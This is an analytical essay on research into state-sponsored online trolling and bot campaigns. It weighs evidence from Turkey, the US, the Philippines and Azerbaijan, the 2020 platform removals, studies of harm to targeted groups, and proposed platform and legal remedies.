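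The inference is weak, because an attack with no state behind it would also show no sign of officials. Suppose that no official would be visible in 90% of well-hidden state campaigns and 95% of spontaneous ones. Someone who started out thinking there was a 50% chance of state involvement should then lower that to 49% on finding no official. If seeing officials and not seeing them both counted as evidence of a state operation, nothing about their visibility could count against one.

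The sequence is also doubtful. Karan told the researchers that bots had attacked her throughout August 2013, in what she thought was one of the first organised attacks. If she was right, campaigns not led by a politician existed within weeks of the attack on Girit. The International Press Institute says it began regularly monitoring Turkish social media in January 2016, so it had no systematic record of that period either.

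The abuse could also have arisen without state direction. The International Press Institute collected 176 violent threats from the year to January 2017 and found that the trigger was often an article or comment that readers could take as criticism of Turkey, its government or the AKP. Such criticism can anger nationalists who have received no instructions. In interviews with the institute, Mengü and Karan also connected the attacks with sexism in Turkish society, though Mengü said that people high up in politics had embraced the far-right ideas behind it. Leaders can encourage such an atmosphere without choosing the targets.

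Nyst and Monaco offer evidence from outside the three attacks. The AKP had 6,000 "social media representatives", who trained in Ankara to promote the party's views and monitor discussion. The press reported in 2014 that at least 18,000 bots were tweeting in support of Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. In 2015 the Turkish group Hafiza Kolektifi mapped a network of anonymous pro-AKP trolls and found that Mustafa Varank, one of Erdoğan's close advisers, was connected to it. In a leaked recording, Erdoğan's daughter asked Varank to have "AK trolls" boost her presence online.

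This is much better evidence than the absence of officials. It shows that people close to Erdoğan knew of organised trolls and expected to be able to call on them. That makes it more likely that some of those trolls joined the attacks on Karan and Mengü, but it does not show that anyone ordered the attacks. Tezcan's central place in the network map is weak evidence of state involvement, because a commentator with hundreds of thousands of followers would be central to almost any argument he joined.

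### Candidates and allies

The simpler problem with the American chapter is that three of its four main cases began before Donald Trump held any public office. Trolls threatened the conservative blogger Erick Erickson after he withdrew Trump's invitation to an event, and they sent the Republican consultant Rick Wilson threats to gang-rape his daughter. Lauren Batchelder, an aide to Jeb Bush's campaign, received death and rape threats after she asked Trump a critical question at a public meeting in 2015. Trump called her an "arrogant young woman" on Twitter, and his social media manager, Dan Scavino, posted screenshots of her accounts.

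A candidate is not a state, so these attacks do not meet the report's own definition. Yet the chapter says that "state-sponsored trolling attacks continued" after the inauguration, which implies that the earlier ones qualified. The fourth case, from early 2017, did happen after the inauguration. Trolls attacked the law professor Rosa Brooks after Breitbart, a right-wing news site, portrayed a column of hers as a call for a military coup. The link to the government was Steve Bannon, who had run Breitbart before joining the White House, but the report doesn't show that he or any other official was involved in the attack.

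The chapter's better argument is that Scavino became the White House director of social media, so a person who had pointed trolls towards a critic now did a similar job for a government. That was a reason to watch what the White House did next, but it doesn't make the earlier attack on Batchelder state-sponsored.

The third and fourth categories use "sponsored" more broadly than usual, since the word normally suggests money, orders or other support. Nyst and Monaco have a serious reason for including them, because governments deliberately keep their distance and requiring proof of an order would favor the governments that best hide their involvement. This reasoning works well for incitement by someone in office, because when a mayor names a journalist and supplies the hashtag, an official act has helped to cause the harm. It is weaker for commentators, because a government's supporters often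 attack its critics without being asked.

The fourth category is harder to defend. Chinese officials cited the abuse of the French journalist after it had happened, so their response could not have caused it. They were responsible for the decision about her visa and perhaps for encouraging later attacks. The report also treats the fact that India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, followed at least 26 known troll accounts on Twitter as a sign of endorsement. He hosted a reception that many of the trolls attended, which is stronger evidence of approval, but neither fact shows that his government supported a particular campaign.

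### Platform removals in 2020

Two years later, Facebook and Twitter removed networks connected with four of the seven countries. Unlike Nyst and Monaco, the platforms had access to technical information about accounts.

| Country | Platform and month | Removed | Linked by the platform to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philippines | Facebook, September 2020 | 64 Facebook accounts, 32 Pages, 33 Instagram accounts | The military and police |
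| Azerbaijan | Facebook, October 2020 | 589 Facebook accounts, 7,665 Pages, 437 Instagram accounts | The ruling party's youth union |
| Ecuador and Canada | Facebook, July 2020 | 38 Facebook accounts, 76 Pages, 55 Instagram accounts | A public relations firm, political consultants and former government employees |
| Turkey | Twitter, June 2020 | 7,340 accounts | The ruling party's youth wing |

The Philippine removal supports the 2018 report best. In *Removing Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior*, Gleicher (2020) described a network of fake accounts that criticised communists, young activists and the opposition. DFRLab's *Facebook removes inauthentic assets linked to the Philippine military* (2020) adds that the network "red-tagged" Duterte's critics, or branded them as communists, and that Rappler had investigated the network and been one of its targets. Nyst and Monaco had already reported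 that the head of the armed forces apologised to Ressa because serving soldiers had spread false stories about her and joined in attacks. The apology left open whether the soldiers were acting on their own, but a network of fake accounts linked to both the military and the police makes that less likely.

On the same day, Facebook removed another network, which it traced to individuals in China's Fujian province. Accounts in this network praised Duterte and criticised Rappler, among other things. A Rappler journalist who read a hostile post could not have known whether it came from a Philippine soldier, someone in Fujian or an ordinary Duterte supporter.

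A second post by Gleicher, on Azerbaijan, described people who created thousands of Facebook Pages that looked like personal profiles and used them to praise the government and criticise the opposition. They commented on weekdays during working hours, in what appeared to be regular shifts. A bot detector would miss this kind of organised human labour. The post also fits the 2018 account of youth groups doing the government's work, although Facebook named the ruling party's youth union, not Ireli.

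A Guardian investigation carried by the Taipei Times (2021) found that Sophie Zhang, a Facebook employee, had warned managers about the network in August 2019, 14 months before the company removed it. The campaign, which targeted independent news outlets and opposition politicians, was back within six months. Global Voices' *How Azerbaijan's government abused Facebook's loopholes* (2021) also reported that the problem had continued. In 2021 Facebook removed another Azerbaijani network, this one linked to people associated with the Defence Ministry. Facebook told the security expert Samvel Martirosyan that it had found no connection between the two networks (1lurer, 2021), so attributing the first to one body did not establish who was behind the second.

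The Ecuadorian removal adds little evidence of state involvement. Facebook's *July 2020 Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior Report* (2020) named Estraterra, a public relations firm based in Canada, but no serving government, and Correa had left office three years earlier. DFRLab's *Facebook takes down inauthentic assets targeting multiple Latin American elections* (2020) describes pages that posed as independent news outlets and targeted politicians and elections in several countries. Estraterra's role resembles the outsourcing to private firms that Nyst and Monaco had found under Correa, but it isn't evidence about the attacks on Roldós or Crudo Ecuador.

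In the Turkish case, Twitter (2020) cited "technical signals" that connected the accounts to the AKP's youth wing. Many were fake, and the operators had hijacked others, including some that belonged to organisations critical of the government. The Turkish government denied the link and accused Twitter of political bias. The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Political Retweet Rings and Compromised Accounts* counted about 37 million tweets from the network, which promoted the AKP and criticised two opposition parties.

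This confirms that part of the ruling party's organisation ran many covert accounts, as Nyst and Monaco had suspected. But Twitter described accounts that amplified political messages, and its announcement does not mention harassment of journalists or any of the three women. Twitter also called the operators "state actors", although it had named a party's youth wing. Nyst and Monaco likewise treated the party as the state, though the difference may be small in a country that one party has governed since 2003.

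Twitter published the removed accounts' tweets for outsiders to study, but its announcement did not set out the technical signals behind the attribution. In *Information Operations in Turkey*, Merhi, Rajtmajer and Lee (2021) found accounts that were still active and appeared to belong to the same network. Twitter later suspended 30% of them. This suggests that the operation survived the removal, though a suspension shows only that Twitter thought an account had broken its rules, not that the party controlled it.

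## Documenting the harm and choosing remedies

In 2019 the lab published its main research on how online attacks affect their targets. The series, *The Human Consequences of Computational Propaganda*, was edited by Katie Joseff and Samuel Woolley and covers eight groups around the 2018 American midterm elections: Muslim, Latino and Jewish Americans, moderate Republicans, Black women gun owners, environmental activists, immigration activists, and campaigners on both sides of the abortion debate. Where possible, the Institute for the Future worked with authors and experts who represented the groups they covered. The series combined interviews with Twitter data, though some papers had no interviews and the Latino study used Reddit.

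The Institute for the Future announced that these groups had faced attacks at a "disproportionally high level compared to other groups", and that the attacks had succeeded in damaging their political involvement. The announcement combines three claims that each need different evidence: that people in these groups were attacked, that the attacks drove them from public life, and that these groups suffered more than others.

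### The abortion debate on Twitter

For *Women's Reproductive Rights* (2019), Nonnecke, Martin del Campo and colleagues collected more than 1.7 million tweets from 463,261 accounts between 27 August and 7 September 2018, a period that included the Senate's first hearing on Brett Kavanaugh's nomination to the Supreme Court. They mapped which accounts mentioned each other, picked the 836 that most often linked other accounts, and ran those through Botometer. It gave 137 of them (16%) a score of at least 0.6, the study's threshold for counting an account as a bot. Even if Botometer made no errors, 16% would not be an estimate for the whole debate, because the 836 accounts were less than 0.2% of the total and were chosen for their prominence.

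Nonnecke and colleagues then examined all 872 tweets from the ten most central suspected bots, five on each side. Two trained coders rated each tweet and agreed almost perfectly. They found harassment in 103 tweets, hate speech in one and political divisiveness in 181. Any vulgar or insulting language counted as harassment, whether or not it was aimed at a particular person.

| Suspected bots | Tweets | Harassing | Divisive |
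|---|---|---|---|
| Five pro-choice accounts | 727 | 48 (6.6%) | 142 (19.5%) |
| Five pro-life accounts | 145 | 55 (37.9%) | 39 (26.9%) |

The study concluded that pro-life bots were more likely to harass and pro-choice bots more likely to spread divisiveness. But the pro-choice accounts sent more divisive tweets in total only because they tweeted five times as much. The pro-life accounts had a higher rate of divisive tweets as well. The gap in harassment is large, but one account sent 29 of the 55 harassing pro-life tweets.

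Nonnecke and colleagues also traced two false claims about Planned Parenthood, which provides abortions. One was that it sold fetal tissue for profit. The other relied on a shortened quotation from its founder, Margaret Sanger. She had written that she did not want word to spread that the organisation meant to "exterminate the Negro population", but the shortened version made this sound like her plan. More than a dozen suspected bots posted the altered quotation, and other accounts retweeted it thousands of times.

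Nonnecke and colleagues coded only the suspected bots' tweets, so the study has no comparison group, a limitation they acknowledged. About 12% of those tweets were harassing. If equally prominent people were just as abusive, the bots added to the volume of abuse without making the debate more abusive on average. The study also has no interviews, so it cannot show how anyone responded.

### Attack, withdrawal and unequal treatment

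The messages themselves or credible testimony are enough to show that people came under attack, and the series has both. BuzzFeed News' *Vulnerable Groups Could Be Targeted And Silenced Online Ahead Of 2020 Election* reported several examples. Immigration activists said somebody had added false information to a leaflet about people's rights when immigration officers stop them. A member of the Council on American-Islamic Relations, a Muslim civil rights group, said that "haters" had taken over the hashtag #CAIR.

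The Latino study fits the claim less well. For *Anti-Latinx Computational Propaganda in the United States*, Flores-Saviaga and Savage (2019) collected 1,463 Reddit posts by 968 users over a year. They labelled 41.5% of the most active users "trolls" because those users belonged to r/The_Donald, a pro-Trump forum. Some of these users mocked Latinos but also urged them to vote Republican, which is an attempt to recruit voters rather than silence them. The researchers reported a lack of neutral voices, yet they classed another 41.5% of the most active users as neutral. The neutral users started group discussions about as often as the trolls did.

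The lab's papers don't compare targets' activity before and after an attack with that of similar people who weren't attacked. Researchers would need this comparison to show that attacks drove people from public life. Suppose 30 of 100 targeted activists stop posting about politics after an election. If 25 of 100 similar activists who weren't targeted also stop, the attacks may explain only five of the 30 departures.

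Their interviews do show real harm. The director of a CAIR chapter said there were too many hateful accounts to mute or block because "it can't be a full-time job". In the study published by ADL, a man called Jeff said he had come to expect abuse and no longer thought about it. Neither statement shows that the speaker had withdrawn from public life, but interviews could miss the worst cases, since people who have withdrawn are harder to find. Woolley told BuzzFeed News that "we think" the attacks aimed to create a "spiral of silence", which was more careful than the wording of the institute's announcement.

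Unequal treatment is the least supported of the three claims. Testing it would require taking the same measurements in groups that researchers had not chosen as likely targets, and the series included no such group. Woolley had already written in *It's Time to Examine How Online Disinformation Affects Social Groups* (July 2018) that minorities and single-issue voters were "frequently and disproportionately" the targets, so the case studies started from this idea and did not test it.

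A 2019 ADL survey, which BuzzFeed News cited, comes closer, finding that 27% of Black Americans, 30% of Latinos, 35% of Muslims and 63% of LGBTQ+ people had experienced online harassment because of their identity. This is good evidence that such harassment is a heavy burden on minorities, but the survey was not about political campaigns, and these figures don't cover moderate Republicans or environmental activists. In 2021, CDT's *Facts and their Discontents* still listed important unresolved questions and methodological problems in research on disinformation, race and gender.

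In another study of the midterms, at least half of the tweets mentioning Ilhan Omar, a Muslim candidate for Congress, contained hate speech, as did about a third of those mentioning Rashida Tlaib, according to Washington State University's *WSU professor leads investigation into Islamophobia online*. A small number of accounts were responsible for much of it. Penn State's *Political Islamophobia may look different online* adds that Muslim candidates generally had better experiences with voters face to face. Omar and Tlaib both won their seats, so even abuse on this scale does not always make candidates quit, though those who win may be unusually resilient.

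### Silencing a target and persuading an audience

A campaign can succeed by getting one reporter to drop a story, even if it persuades no readers, and it can also persuade readers without silencing its target. Researchers measuring silencing therefore have to study the target, while those measuring persuasion have to compare people who saw the messages with similar people who did not.

The evidence that covert posts persuade people is weak. Eady and colleagues (2023) linked a survey of about 1,500 Americans to the Russian troll posts in their Twitter feeds during the 2016 election. They found no meaningful relationship between seeing the posts and changes in attitudes or voting. Users who strongly identified as Republicans saw far more of the posts than others did, and 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposure. The study covered only Twitter and could not rule out small effects.

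Campaigns may also have aims that a survey of opinions would miss. *Asymmetric Flooding as a Tool for Foreign Influence on Social Media* reports that Russian trolls posing as conservatives increased the political content they sent to their community. The paper suggests the operators may have used non-political posts to control how much attention people paid to politics.

In *Bots and Computational Propaganda*, Woolley cited an experiment in which bots sharing opposing views increased polarisation. This appears to be a 2018 study by Christopher Bail and colleagues, although he credits other researchers. Bail's team paid people to follow bots that retweeted real politicians and commentators from the other side, so the result is weak evidence about fake accounts.

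Conversation may be more persuasive than posts. In an experiment by Lin and colleagues (2025), a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters nearly four points towards her on a 100-point scale. Those voters had agreed to a conversation, which is very different from glimpsing a troll's tweet. Even so, the weak effects of the 2016 campaign no longer reliably indicate what automated accounts can do. None of these studies tests whether abuse silences people.

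### What platforms could do

In their 2018 report, Nyst and Monaco argued that legal change would be slow and that in the short term only technology companies could curb state-sponsored trolling. Woolley later took a tougher line on the companies in more than thirty proposals written with Ann Ravel, a former chair of the Federal Election Commission, and Hamsini Sridharan of MapLight, a non-profit that tracks money in politics. The Institute for the Future's *New Policy Platform Outlines Solutions to Address Deceptive Digital Politics* describes their call for a new government authority to investigate who really pays for online political activity. Sridharan said companies could not be left to police themselves.

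These proposals had little evidence behind them, a problem common to the field. Carnegie Endowment (2024) found that leaders often don't realise how little is known about whether the policies experts recommend actually work.

Nyst and Monaco wanted platforms to detect attacks by governments or their proxies and flag them to users. Bystanders would then be less likely to join in, and targets would know that the attack was not spontaneous. The columnist Leonid Bershidsky, writing in TechCentral, called the search for such accounts a game of whack-a-mole and preferred to give targets better tools. His objection is only partly right, because a warning could help a target even if the platform missed many accounts.

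False accusations are a more serious problem. If one account in 1,000 is linked to a state, a detector that catches 90% of state-linked accounts and mistakenly flags 1% of the rest will flag 900 accounts correctly and 9,990 wrongly in every million. Nyst and Monaco did not suggest an acceptable error rate.

Platforms have mostly responded by removing covert networks and disclosing them afterwards. In 2018 Twitter published data on thousands of Russian troll accounts. In 2020 it began labelling official government accounts and state media, but it dropped the media labels in 2023. In November 2025 X began showing the country where an account is based. This can expose a foreigner posing as a local, but most of the campaigns in the 2018 report were domestic.

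The report also proposed that platforms require users to label their automated accounts. Bershidsky replied that troll farms would be reluctant to comply. Nyst and Monaco had argued that a label would barely restrict speech, and they also wanted platforms to detect bots themselves, though they admitted that this was "an inexact science". Mandatory labels could at least give platforms a clear reason to remove unlabeled bots, but platforms would still have to find those bots.

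California passed a law of this kind in 2018. It bans using an undisclosed bot to deceive people in order to influence a vote or a sale, but it does not require platforms to find bots. Twitter introduced a voluntary label for automated accounts in 2022. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies to design chatbots and similar systems so that people know they are dealing with a machine.

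Bot labels would not have stopped much of the abuse the lab studied. The German Marshall Fund's *Islamophobia and Gab*, which Woolley and Monaco wrote with Roya Pakzad, found that real people in the United States spread much of the material directed at minority and issue groups in 2018. A campaign can now also have AI write personalised messages for real supporters to post, and bot labels would not apply to those accounts.

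Platforms take time to review complaints, but Nyst and Monaco recognised that automatically deleting every reported post would harm free expression. They suggested marking such posts as "reported" immediately and letting users publicly dispute a claim until someone had checked it. But their own cases include trolls who made false reports to get their targets suspended, and the proposal has no safeguard to stop the same trolls from reporting a journalist's article and putting a warning on it within minutes.

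The lab's research on journalism gives another reason for caution. *Digital Propaganda and the News* describes an experiment in which people in networks judged news stories. Labelling stories simply as true or false could spread errors in less-informed networks, while rating credibility on a continuous scale made judgements more accurate. A "reported" mark is cruder than either, since it shows only that somebody complained.

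Twitter's Community Notes, which began as a trial in 2021, lets users add context to posts. A note appears only when people who usually disagree rate it as helpful. This makes the system harder for one side to abuse, but also slower. Meta adopted a similar system in the United States in 2025 when it ended its fact-checking programme there. The EU's Digital Services Act instead requires platforms to provide a way to report illegal content and to prioritise reports from approved expert groups.

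None of this does much to help someone receiving ninety hateful messages an hour. Bershidsky pointed out that platforms made people report individual messages rather than whole campaigns. The 2019 series called for a standard response to mass attacks and for controls beyond muting and blocking. In 2021, Twitter began testing one such control, Safety Mode, which automatically blocked abusive accounts for a week.

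### Changing the law

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act shields platforms in the United States from most liability for what their users post. Nyst and Monaco drew on a proposal by the researcher Tim Hwang to add limited exceptions, for example where foreign interests break election law or unlabelled bots and paid agents pose as genuine users. The exceptions would give platforms a legal reason to look for such activity. Hwang kept them narrow to address the usual objection that a company facing lawsuits will delete lawful posts to be safe. He opposed removing protection for falsehoods, defamation or invasions of privacy.

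Such exceptions would cover only some of the harassment in the lab's reports, because a real citizen who threatens a journalist is neither a bot nor a foreign interest. In *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023), the Supreme Court had a chance to narrow Section 230 but decided the case without interpreting the statute. Congress acted more directly with the Take It Down Act of 2025, which requires platforms to remove nonconsensual intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request. The Act helps victims of one kind of abuse that often targets women but doesn't cover ordinary threats or political smears.

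The report's most far-reaching proposals concerned free speech. Under the First Amendment, the government can punish people for advocating violence only if they intend to cause imminent lawless action and are likely to do so. Nyst and Monaco, who noted that they were not experts in American law, passed on suggestions by the law professor Tim Wu. One was to treat a harassment campaign involving officials as an act of the state, which would subject it to constitutional limits. Another was to build on the federal law against cyberstalking. They also argued that international human rights law allows governments to require platforms to remove some hate speech, harassment and disinformation.

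Governments that harass their critics could use the new limits against them. President Correa of Ecuador said that people could not "insult or defame in the name of freedom of expression", and promised to answer a critical tweet with 10,000 tweets calling its author a coward. Nyst and Monaco accepted that vague definitions could lead platforms to suppress legitimate speech, and asked for transparency and due process. But they rejected the idea that more speech is a sufficient answer to hate, because platforms' algorithms favour controversial posts and do not give everyone an equal hearing. This is a good criticism of the algorithms, but it doesn't explain how to protect people in a country whose courts already serve the government.

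Wu's idea about officials avoids some of this danger because it restricts the state rather than its critics. It would still require proof that an official was involved, and the lab's looser categories of state responsibility would probably not be enough in court.

American law has since moved away from the report's broader proposals. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors in a threats case must show that the sender at least recklessly ignored the risk of seeming threatening. A year later, in *Moody v. NetChoice*, the Court treated platforms' decisions about which posts to show as protected expression, which makes it harder for governments to dictate those decisions. The European Union has gone further towards the kind of regulation that Nyst and Monaco wanted by requiring the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks to fundamental rights and elections.

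### Designers, journalists and outside investigators

Woolley also worked on preventing harm before products reached the public. He and the game designer Jane McGonigal wrote the *Ethical OS* toolkit for the institute and the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation, according to his *Academic Curriculum Vitae* (Woolley, 2024). The toolkit helps technology designers think through how people might misuse their products. In the CV, Woolley credits the institute, not the lab.

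The lab did the journalism research itself, surveying and interviewing journalists and experts. It recommended help in six areas: training on false information, guidelines for reporting it, legal and operational security, mental health support, ways to hold people accountable, and media literacy education. Many journalists said they would benefit from better mental health resources. Some suspected that burnout and harassment might keep women and minorities out of the profession, but the institute called for more research on this. Newsrooms can provide counselling or security advice without finding out who is behind an attack, which makes these remedies easier to adopt than most of the others.

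Flagging state-linked accounts, by contrast, depends on people outside the platforms who can check the companies' accusations and find accounts the companies miss. That work has lost much of its support in the United States. The Stanford Internet Observatory, which analysed the Turkish network that Twitter removed in 2020, lost most of its staff in 2024 after lawsuits and pressure from Republicans in Congress. In 2025 the Trump administration disbanded the FBI's task force on foreign influence and closed the State Department office that countered foreign disinformation. The National Science Foundation also cancelled grants for research on misinformation that year.

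The foundation had helped start this line of research. According to Woolley's CV, it gave $218,825 to a project on political bots that ran from 2014 to 2016, before the subject was widely known. The lab itself had a budget of about $700,000 a year from private foundations, so such work can survive without federal money. Long studies that follow targets and comparison groups could test whether attacks silence people, but they would be expensive and need data that platforms have become less willing to share. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.
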